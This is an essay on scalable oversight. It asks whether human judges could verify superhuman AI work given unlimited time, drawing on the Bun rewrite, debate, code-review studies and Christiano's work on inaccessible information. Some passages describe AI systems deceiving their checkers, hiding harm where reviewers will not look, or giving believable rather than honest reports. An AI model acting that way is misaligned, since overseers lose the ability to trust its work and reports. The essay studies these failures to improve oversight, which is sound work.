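# Can people verify superhuman work if given unlimited time, and does the time limit matter?

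## What it means to verify work one could not have done

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for judging an AI system's work that are meant to keep working when the system is more capable than its judges. A judge is whoever decides whether the work is correct or good, such as a programmer reading code, a referee reading a proof or, in mathematical models, a weak computer program. People use these verdicts to decide what to put into service, and AI companies use them to train the next models. As the systems improve, judges more often face work that they could not have produced. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong at that point, and a useful way to sort out the disagreement is to ask which failures would remain if the judge had unlimited time.

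### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had to decide whether to accept a code change that added more than a million lines, none of which he had typed. Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month. He had up to 64 copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, translate the toolkit from the programming language Zig into another, Rust (Bun, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. The job took eleven days. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, one reviewer would need more than 300 working days just to read the result.

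Sumner monitored the process and read outputs along the way, but he relied mainly on a test suite and a second group of Claude copies to judge the work. The test suite had a million assertions, each checking that the program gives an expected result. The Claude copies saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner accepted the change once every test passed on six platforms.

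Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project and has little affection for Bun, thinks these checks were not enough. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, points out that the same test suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the old code, so passing it was weak evidence that a million new lines, which no person had reviewed, were correct. This is a good objection to relying on the tests alone, but Bun also had the reviewing models and Rust's compiler, which rejects some kinds of memory error. The record since then is mixed. A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), counts 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the developers say they have fixed. But Anthropic's programming tool has run on the new version since June, and Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that "barely anyone noticed".

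One of the bugs that the reviewing models caught before the merge shows why a human verdict could fail here. The new code passed a communication channel to a library to be closed, then immediately released the channel's memory. Because the library closes channels after a short delay, it would have kept using the memory after its release and then released it a second time. The faulty line compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer with three minutes for the whole file would probably miss the bug, but might well find it in an hour. A reviewer who didn't know about the library's delay could spend a year on the line without finding it. A reviewer who knew the library well might still approve the line on every reading because it resembles a hundred correct ones.

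### Three ways to fail

Those three reviewers need different remedies. The first faces a time limit, so more hours, helpers or attention would remove the failure. The second faces a comprehension limit, and the failure would remain however much time was allowed, because the reviewer cannot grasp what the work depends on. Whether a year of staring could include a week with the library's manual matters a good deal and is discussed again below. The third understands the work and has enough time, but still makes a mistake.

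Two standard definitions of scalable oversight, compared by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe different problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight, which concerns how much oversight is available. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which concerns human ability. Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of oversight available will become a constraint long before human ability does.

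There is plenty of evidence that reviewers at software companies are short of time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the drop in reviewer comments did not visibly let more bad code through. But automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking, and a serious flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone fixes it.

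Comprehension is harder to measure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of automated code review paid for the survey, and people's confidence is a poor guide to what they understand. The low figure may also reflect hurried reviewing as much as difficulty in understanding the code.

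*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists possible causes of the third failure: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. More time might fix lapses of attention, but there is no obvious reason it would fix a moral blind spot.

### Error plotted against time

An experiment can distinguish a shortage of time from the other two failures. Researchers give judges tasks with known answers, vary the time allowed, and plot the share of wrong verdicts against it. If the share keeps falling towards zero as the time increases, the judges were limited by time. If it levels off above zero, there is an error floor, the rate of wrong verdicts that remains however much time the judges have.

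Psychologists have drawn such curves for decades, mostly for decisions that take seconds or less. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* describes the typical shape proposed by the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren: a short delay during which people do no better than chance, a steep rise in accuracy, then a ceiling that extra time does not lift. A simple formula captures the last two parts:

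error(t) = floor + (start − floor) · e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time allowed, "start" is the error rate of a judge who guesses at once, and τ (tau) is the time it takes for the gap between the error rate and the floor to shrink to about 37% of its previous size. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for two imaginary judges. Half of the work they see is faulty, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Judge A is slow (τ = 10 hours) but has a floor of 0%, while Judge B is quick (τ = 2 hours) but has a floor of 20%.

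| Time allowed | Judge A's error rate | Judge B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 45% | 38% |
| 5 hours | 30% | 22% |
| 10 hours | 18% | 20% |
| 20 hours | 7% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 1% | 20% |

The curves cross at about nine hours, so an experiment lasting one afternoon would favor Judge B, even though no amount of time can make Judge B reliable. Short experiments therefore reveal little about floors. A flat stretch is also weak evidence of a floor, since a judge may make no progress for a week while learning a subject and then start to improve. A floor of zero doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful in practice, because Judge A would still count as merely short of time with a τ of a thousand years.

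The experimenter also has to set the time, rather than just record how long people took. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, note that in complex attentional tasks people's correct answers commonly come faster than their wrong ones. Someone plotting accuracy against time taken could then conclude that thinking longer makes people worse, when in fact people just take longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong.

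A floor alone doesn't show why judges err, because it can appear both when they cannot understand the work and when they understand it but still judge it wrongly. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to independent examiners without help from an AI, much as in a thesis defence. Judges could be examined in the same way. If they pass but still give wrong verdicts, the problem is their judgement. If they fail, and their verdicts improve once someone teaches them the missing idea, they lacked understanding.

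All of this presupposes a way to tell whether a judgment is correct. AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory, even when nobody can recognize it immediately. For work beyond every human expert, there may be no known answers against which to grade the judges, so experimenters use substitutes, for example by giving non-experts tasks that experts can settle. How far the results apply to work beyond the experts is disputed.

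### What unlimited time includes

"Unlimited time" can mean several different conditions. In the simplest, the judge sits alone with the finished work and thinks. Others add things that a person with endless time could plausibly obtain, and each addition can move a failure from one category to another.

Without notes, even a tireless reader of Bun would be limited by memory, because nobody can hold a million lines of code in mind. Study matters more than notes. The reviewer who did not know how the library closes channels is limited by comprehension if study isn't allowed, but only by time, perhaps a week, if it is. Much of the dispute over whether people could ever understand superhuman work is about how much study each side assumes, and whether some ideas would stay out of reach even after all of it.

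Helpers reduce the time a check takes. Three hundred readers could get through Bun in about a day, provided that no fault spans two readers' shares. Helpers can also lower the floor on the error rate if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each judge errs on 20% of cases, a majority vote of eleven would be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if all eleven share a misconception, a vote will not correct it. AISI's agenda includes the question of whether pooling ratings, or having raters discuss cases before they decide, would improve verdicts in practice.

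Being able to run experiments changes what a verifier has to do. AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether or how it will run. If they are allowed to run it, they can find out, at least for the inputs they try. Bun's test suite did this a million times, and Kelley's complaint is about the inputs that nobody tried.

The most contested aid is an explanation from the AI whose work is under review. It could supply the idea the judge lacks, but it could also persuade the judge of something wrong, and Sumner deliberately kept the author's reasoning from his reviewing models. Other AI assistants carry a milder version of this risk, since people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice uncritically. AISI's agenda lists both problems as open questions, along with whether more time to reflect helps the training of AI models at all, given that slower raters produce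 fewer ratings. A claim that people could verify anything "given enough time" means little unless its author says which of these aids the judge may use.

### Solving, checking and a bounded verifier

Several arguments about oversight use ideas from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. The central contrast is between solving a problem and checking a solution. A person can check a completed Sudoku in a couple of minutes by making sure that it keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Someone solving a Sudoku with 50 blank cells faces 9^50 ways to fill them in, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros. Clever methods skip nearly all of these, and a computer solves an ordinary Sudoku instantly, but nobody knows a method that always keeps the work from growing explosively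 as the grid gets larger.

Theorists call growth polynomial when the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and exponential when it grows like 2^n. At n = 10 the difference is modest, 100 steps against 1,024. At n = 50, n² is 2,500 steps and 2^n is about 10^15, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second 13 days. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2^n steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

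P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. If games last 20 moves with ten options each, there are 10^20 possible games, but a computer can play them through one at a time and reuse the same memory. A "yes" here has no obvious short proof, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, though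 nobody has proved it.

Checking a proof involves a powerful but untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power, usually only polynomial time. A good procedure lets an honest prover get true claims accepted, while no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. A powerful AI and a human judge are in a similar position, which motivates debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge. According to a summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), optimal play in a debate lets a polynomial-time judge answer questions in PSPACE.

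Checking work is not always easier than doing it, although people often draw that rule from the Sudoku example. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that for the database project he helps to run, creating a change with AI now takes much less effort than reviewing one. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a Sudoku has a complete definition of success and every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, while a code change usually has neither. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem.

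Theorems about verification also have content only because they limit the verifier's time. A question is decidable if some program always reaches the right answer eventually. With unlimited time, a computer can settle any decidable question without a prover's help, for example by trying every way of filling the grid or playing out every game. A person with endless paper and patience could in principle do the same computation by hand without understanding why it works, though someone who slips once in 10,000 steps would make about a hundred slips in a million.

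Many questions about AI systems' work can't be settled by running a program. Nobody can write down the procedure by which a person decides that one summary is more honest than another. Theorists model such judgements with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. A human-judgement oracle treats a person's answer this way, so that one can count how often a method has to consult the person. At five minutes a consultation, 20 consultations take under two hours, while 2^20 would take one person more than 40 working years. But in its basic form the oracle always gives the right answer, which assumes an error floor of zero. A theorem that cuts the number of consultations from a million to 20 therefore shows how to save the judge's time while assuming that the judge's answers are correct.

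## The view that time and labour are the limit

The most hopeful account of the problem is that people could judge almost any single piece of AI work if they spent enough time and labour on it, and that they fail only because they can't spend that much on every piece. Buck Shlegeris (2024), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for this view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes too many actions for people to investigate them all, even though a person would eventually understand any one of them after a long investigation. Discussions of oversight usually imagine a very powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human can understand, and he accepts that this could happen too. On his view, a good oversight method helps people reach better verdicts in the same amount of time.

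The discussion below the essay gives an example of what understanding an action, in this sense, requires. An AI submits a code change to fix a bug. The reviewer needs to learn what the change was for, read the relevant parts of the program and the AI's tests, and perhaps go through a record of everything the AI did. The reviewer should then be able to say how good the fix is and whether it adds a security hole, but needn't know what the best fix would have been. Study is part of the investigation, so the Bun reviewer's unfamiliarity with the library counts as a shortage of time.

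Shlegeris is confident partly because he expects much of the danger to come from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by one of these systems would pass the check it would get in practice, but implausible that it would pass a check that used the project's entire budget.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes a human parallel from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State and slipped in a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed the laws did not notice. A knowledgeable lawyer who read the whole text slowly would probably have caught the phrases, but hiring one to do that for every draft would be expensive.

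### Eighteen minutes per output

Suppose a company has 20 experts who each spend 150 hours a month judging AI work, for a total of 3,000 hours. Its AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, and a proper check of one takes 40 hours. Checking everything would take 400,000 hours a month, or about 2,700 experts. The company could instead give every output 18 minutes and miss any flaw that takes longer than that to find. Or it could check 75 outputs properly and ignore the other 9,925. If 100 of the month's outputs had serious flaws, a random sample of 75 would contain none of them about 47% of the time.

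The staff in this example are able to check any of the outputs properly. They could spend all 3,000 hours on one, which is 75 times as long as a proper check takes. If a tool cut each check from 40 hours to four, they could check a random sample of 750 outputs, which would almost certainly include some of the flawed ones. The company would then know that its AI makes serious mistakes, but it would still miss about 92 of the 100 flawed outputs. Sampling can therefore be good enough for measuring a system but useless for stopping one catastrophic action.

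Shlegeris distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. Throughput is the number of verdicts the staff can give in a month, and latency is how long each verdict takes. Hiring 2,700 experts would fix the company's throughput, but each verdict would still take a working week unless several people could share a check. That delay matters if an AI agent has to wait for approval before doing something potentially catastrophic. It also matters when training updates a model continuously, because a late verdict is about the behavior of a version that no longer exists.

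Shlegeris concedes that some actions may be so subtle that judging one would take more labour than the entire project has. For those actions, it makes no difference whether people lack the time to check or would fail even with unlimited time. In the example above, this would apply to any output that needs more than 3,000 hours to judge. He thinks the distinction still matters in practice, because a project with many actions to oversee will never allot close to its total hours to one of them.

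The concession makes Shlegeris's view hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a failed check needed more hours. Evidence of an error floor, meaning a rate of mistakes that more time doesn't reduce, would count against it. He asks for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources people put into it, for example when they search code for deliberately hidden weaknesses.

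### A few careful labels or many quick ones

If people lack hours, they have to decide how to divide them among labels, the verdicts a developer uses to train a model. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to give them far fewer labels than today's systems get and to spend much more on each. Our imaginary company could comfortably produce 75 forty-hour labels a month, so this strategy would work for it if 75 were enough.

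Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. They trained an AI model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) first on cheap labels from a much smaller model, then on good labels from the tests' answer keys. They set notional prices of $1 for a good label and 10 cents for a cheap one. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. A mixture worked best at $256 to $512, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 upwards.

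Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service may have contributed to the result. Their experiment used no human judges, and the good labels were accurate because they came from an answer key. The result therefore shows how to spend money on accurate verdicts when money can buy them, but the dispute is about whether 40 hours of an expert's time would produce one.

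Later work on preference data, in which judges say which of two answers is better, also favours care over volume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of models that score other models' answers, found that 12 million uncurated comparisons added almost nothing. About 290,000 comparisons curated by people and AI together were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. A theoretical analysis, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), similarly recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce, and collecting more comparisons when an AI can label them cheaply.

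Developers can also use a small set of labels to produce more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier that learned from 500 original labels, using a model's internal activity, and then labelled the remaining data. Training on the classifier's labels worked about as well as training on between 1,000 and 2,500 original ones.

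These savings are real, but they were made on easy judgements. Skywork-Reward-V2 used fewer than 20 annotators over nine months, and they spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison.

### Review after a company doubled its output

He et al. give the most detailed account of what happens when AI increases the amount of work but humans still review it. Their data cover 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company that in June 2025 set a goal of doubling output. To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared each developer's number of monthly code changes before and after that person started using AI, then compared the difference with that of colleagues whose use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half at the usage levels of April 2026. The raw average rose from 21 changes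 a month to 44.

Because the workforce had also grown, the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Reviewing changed a great deal:

| Share of code changes that received | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

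The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. One would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. Changes also took longer to complete. Among those that still got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume rose sharply and 114 at the worst point. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers. These review figures are less certain than the output estimate because they describe trends at a single company, with no comparison group.

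The share of changes that developers later had to undo still did not rise, because reversals per developer went up only 1.4 times while all changes went up 1.8 times. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added to the codebase, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of it than to open a new feature.

This result slightly weakens the view that time is the limit. The study clearly shows that reviewers were short of time, but it gives no evidence that they would have caught more if they had had enough. The AI reviewers may have found what people would have found, or the old human comments may rarely have been about serious faults. Reversals are also a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain, as He and colleagues warn.

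The shortage extends beyond one company. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from more than 200 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after adjusting for how much each person contributes, which suggests that a few very prolific people produce it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors who run fleets of AI agents. But it was only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before these tools existed, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

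Many developers now use AI to make better use of their review time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention. This is the kind of help Shlegeris has in mind, provided the AI points to the right parts.

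### Doing the computation by hand

The case so far rests on a guess about how subtle the work of near-future systems will be. A more general argument applies to any AI that runs on a computer, however clever. It starts from the idea of a mechanical method, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made precise in 1936. A mechanical method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can carry out with paper and pencil. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, such a method demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Every computer program amounts to a method of this kind, including any that an AI runs.

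The extended Church–Turing thesis, a later and stronger claim, holds that a simple standard computer called a Turing machine can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. (Large quantum computers would probably be an exception, but today's AI systems run on ordinary chips.) *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to oversight, on the premise that human judgement and the AI's work are both computations. A version of the AI's work made of steps that people can judge should then be only polynomially longer than the AI's own version. Anyone who accepts the thesis and that premise can't also say that some AI work has no human-checkable form.

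The same essay points out how little comfort this gives, because a polynomial can still be enormous. Suppose an AI needs a million steps, and a person does one step a second without sleeping:

| Length of the human version | Steps | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| the same, n | 10^6 | 12 days |
| n^1.5 | 10^9 | 32 years |
| n^2 | 10^12 | 31,700 years |
| n^3 | 10^18 | 32 billion years |

A million helpers could finish the squared version in 12 days, but only if the steps didn't have to happen in order, and they would have checked only one output. A modern AI also needs far more than a million steps. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce a single word, which would take a person about 6,300 years at one a second, even with no slowdown. Copeland and Shagrir point out more generally in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that the processes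 computer scientists now study go far beyond anything a human computer could carry out.

Even with unlimited time, someone who works through a model's arithmetic by hand will arrive at the model's answer, including any mistake in it. This confirms that the machine ran properly but doesn't show whether the answer is right. Checking that requires steps that bear on the answer's correctness, such as "this study has no clear flaws" or "this clause gives the drafter no new power". The essay's formal model assumes that a program exists for breaking each of the AI's judgements into human judgements like these. The extended thesis alone doesn't supply such a program.

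### Could anyone learn anything?

People who think time is the only limit therefore need a claim about learning as well as one about computing. Informally, a mind is universal if it can eventually learn anything useful that any other mind can learn. The forum discussion *Are human brains universal* tentatively suggests that human minds are universal and chimpanzees' are not. Chimpanzees will never build a rocket, but the discussion identifies nothing similarly useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilization could not, given unlimited time.

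The commenters' disagreement soon narrowed to a single hypothetical case, in which a person's only purpose in life is to understand one theorem by Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Someone else provides for all the person's needs, and experts answer questions at any time. The optimists thought that almost everyone in the discussion would come to understand the theorem, only more slowly than Tao. A sceptic challenged them to teach quantum physics to a person with an IQ of 85. Someone replied that a broken laptop doesn't show that laptops can't run every program. This is a poor answer because about one person in six scores 85 or below, which is far too many to count as broken.

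Nobody has run the experiment, and people who argue about universality on internet forums aren't representative of people in general. But even if the optimists are right about Tao, his theorems are an easier case than superhuman work. A human thought of them, so there is already an explanation that a human can follow, and there are tutors who understand it. Superhuman work might have neither. One commenter gives the example of why one move in the board game Go is better than another. The only good answer may be that the program AlphaGo rates it higher.

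The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the bolder claim that people are universal explainers, able to grasp any explanation there is. A second forum discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, reproduces his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He considers the alternative, that brains lack something no machine could supply, an appeal to the supernatural, because he thinks it implies that part of the world has no explanation.

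The second half of this reply is weak. An explanation that only some minds can grasp is still an explanation, and quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't follow it. Deutsch would say that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't, but Rees was asking whether there is another threshold above us.

In *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and struggle with tasks like finding the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked Deutsch whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, though they might first have to absorb a great deal of the surrounding culture, including its habits of logical thought. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it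 enough to go through the process of learning it. Deutsch's claim is very hard to test because he can attribute any failure to learn to motivation or background.

Several commenters in the second discussion object that carrying out steps is different from understanding them. One says he could probably compute the Ackermann function at (5, 5) if he had infinite time and an infinite notebook. The function grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. He would get the right number without understanding it, because for him understanding means being able to fit a result into a picture of the world and do something further with it. A defender of Deutsch answers that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. That seems a fair reading of the passages, but it removes the best support for Deutsch's claim. It is well established that people can run any program, but if explaining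 is a separate ability, that is not evidence that people can explain everything.

Deutsch would fix slow or forgetful brains by adding hardware until they match whatever they face. Another commenter accepts that he might come to understand anything if his brain were upgraded very gradually, so that each improvement became part of how he thought. But he compares himself now to a child in kindergarten, who could learn to move the symbols of formal logic around without knowing why and might not even notice forgetting a rule. He thinks his enhanced self could not explain its discoveries to his present self.

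## The view that understanding is the limit

Other researchers think a human judge could never understand some superhuman work, however long the judge studied it. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could look at every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then.

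A medieval scholar wouldn't understand the drawings by staring at them, but people did work out those laws over the next six centuries. If "unlimited time" includes that much study and experiment, the scholar lacked only time, and the example doesn't show that understanding is the limit. Showing that would take a case where study wouldn't help either, because the judge can never acquire the missing concept or because there is no explanation to study.

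### A box that makes electricity forever

Rohin Shah and a forum writer called bhauth argued about missing concepts in 2024. Shah helps lead a Google DeepMind safety team that had just summarized its work in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). The team wants to supervise any single output about as well as someone who completely understood the AI's reasons for it. It doesn't think this goal requires supervising huge numbers of outputs, which is the problem Shlegeris considers central. Debate is one of the team's main methods.

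bhauth doubted that arguments can carry everything a mind knows. Someone who says "I can't explain why but that seems unlikely" is sometimes more accurate than someone with a worked-out argument, and neural networks also hold much of their knowledge in this unspoken form. An AI that may use only what it can put into arguments is therefore weaker than the same AI without the restriction. Shah strongly agreed that this was a problem. bhauth also worried that debaters would have to argue about how common something is when nobody can afford to check. Shah was less impressed by this. To show that snow is rare in Africa, he would cite weather data or point out that most of the continent is near the Equator. He wouldn't visit random places to look for snow.

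bhauth replied with a story. An inventor presents a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. Your boss believes it, and you have to argue against the inventor in front of the boss. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know the idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, it runs, and the boss finds this very convincing. If you ask for evidence about machines in general, the inventor points to the sun and the stars, which have produced energy for as long as anyone has watched them.

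Shah saw several ways out. You could argue that the demonstration only shows that the box makes some electricity. The two debaters are also meant to be copies of one AI with the same information, so you should know how the inventor is tricking the boss and be able to explain it. You could put the question to the inventor again in another context, where a liar might give a different answer. Or you could break your claim into smaller ones:

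1. Nothing can create or destroy energy, only change its form.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If claims 1 to 3 are true, the box cannot produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of these claims, and the debate then continues on only one disputed claim. If that is claim 1, you might break it down again into claims such as "scientists have tested this many times" and "the results mostly support it". Eventually the boss rules on something small and concrete. Shah stressed that the boss needn't understand the other claims, since a main point of debate is to oversee claims well without requiring the judge to understand them.

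bhauth objected that the breakdown itself needs the concepts that the boss lacks. A practical number of experiments supports a conclusion about all machines only with the help of abstractions like potential energy and entropy. Without them, each type of machine is a separate case. And what happens if the boss asks "What is energy?" and nobody can explain it?

bhauth has the better of this step. The boss can see that claim 4 is true without knowing what energy is, because the logic would work just as well with a made-up word. But to check claim 3, the boss has to know what would count as a source of energy. Claim 1 has a similar problem, because a swinging pendulum and a draining battery look like tests of the same principle only to someone who already has the concept. Citing scientists gets around this by relying on people who did understand, and a superhuman AI's discoveries might have no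 such people behind them. Shah accepted that the example becomes harder to play out without appeals to authority, though he thought a larger debate could probably still manage it.

Shah's main defence was to reject the premise. He said that debate can work at any scale only if judges are universal, and that a universal judge can't permanently lack a concept. Even if people aren't universal, he doesn't expect the gap between judges and debaters to be so large that judges fail to grasp the debaters' concepts "even given arbitrary amounts of time and arbitrary amounts of explanation". bhauth thought that a difference of about 35 IQ points already creates a gap this large between people, but gave no evidence for the figure. Shah answered that arguments between people are far shorter than the ones he has in mind.

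That is a fair reply, but it makes his position depend on an experiment that nobody has run. AI explanations can also do harm. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that people checking facts did much better when an AI supplied evidence, but that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

### Plans that nobody could check in advance

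Yudkowsky's argument about checking concerns the outputs he thinks matter most. He expects that whoever first builds a very powerful AI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thinks people could not check the AI's plan for such an act before carrying it out. He reasons that if people already knew how to do it, they could do it today without the AI. The plan must therefore rely on something the AI has worked out and people don't know, at the very least that these actions lead to the result they want. This means people can't use their own knowledge of the world to work out everything the plan would do. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world.

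The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who couldn't have come up with a plan also can't check it. Physicists who would never have thought of general relativity were able to test it. Yudkowsky could answer that a plan's consequences run through the whole world, and that the check was supposed to prevent people from trying out a dangerous plan. An AI trying to deceive its checkers would also hide the harm where they were unlikely to look. These are good reasons not to approve a drastic plan just by reading it, but they are less convincing for plans that people can test in small pieces.

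Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the limit is permanent. He writes in the MIRI essay that none of the difficulties it describes would be impossible for human science with 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks they are lethal because people will get neither. This makes his view closer to Shlegeris's than the air conditioner example suggests. Both expect dangerous work to get past the checks it would receive in practice, but Yudkowsky thinks that to fix this, people would need far more than one project's budget and the chance to survive their mistakes.

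### Knowledge that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, a researcher who has proposed ways to build strong judges out of weaker ones, describes a problem that more study might not solve. Suppose developers train an AI to predict what a woman called Alice will say next. They can check each prediction against what she says. To predict well, the AI may build a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but the developers have nothing to check that picture against.

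Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it themselves, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets that information right. For example, a model that has learned to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next month correctly. Everything else is inaccessible. You can read your financial statement and tell whether an argument convinces you, but the statement may not show how much money you really have, and the argument may still be wrong.

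The developers could try to train the AI to report what it knows about Alice's thoughts by rewarding plausible, consistent reports. But an AI that just worked out which report the developers would find most believable would do at least as well on every check they could devise, so they could spend years comparing the two kinds of report without learning which AI was honest. Producing believable reports might also be easier to learn, because an honest AI needs extra machinery to turn its model of Alice's thoughts into words.

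Time does help with some inaccessible information. For example, developers can check a prediction about next year if they can wait until then. Christiano also thinks that even a crude understanding of what goes on inside the AI might be enough to tell honest reports from strategic ones, though he knows of no concrete method for doing this. He doubts that debate, or any method that combines many human judgements, can solve the problem alone.

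He thinks people can't do without the inaccessible facts either. A company that cared only about easily tested numbers would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither would show up in the tests. People who could direct their AIs only by such measures might lose out to AIs that used all the information they had.

### A test of whether a judge could follow anything

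Arguments about what people could ever understand tend to make no progress because people don't say what understanding would involve. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to replace the question with a more precise one. He asks whether a judging system, A, is better informed than a given computation, C. A might be a large, well-organized team of people or a person judging a debate, and C might be an AI. He calls the property he wants "ascription universality".

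Christiano starts by ascribing beliefs to both A and C. This is easy for A, because one can ask it questions. C may not speak any language, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from its behavior. If a chess program chooses a move, the observer might assume it is trying to win and conclude that it believes the move leads to a good position. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, but would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, one could say that it "knows" the number is prime. Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, and A has to do better than C under all of them.

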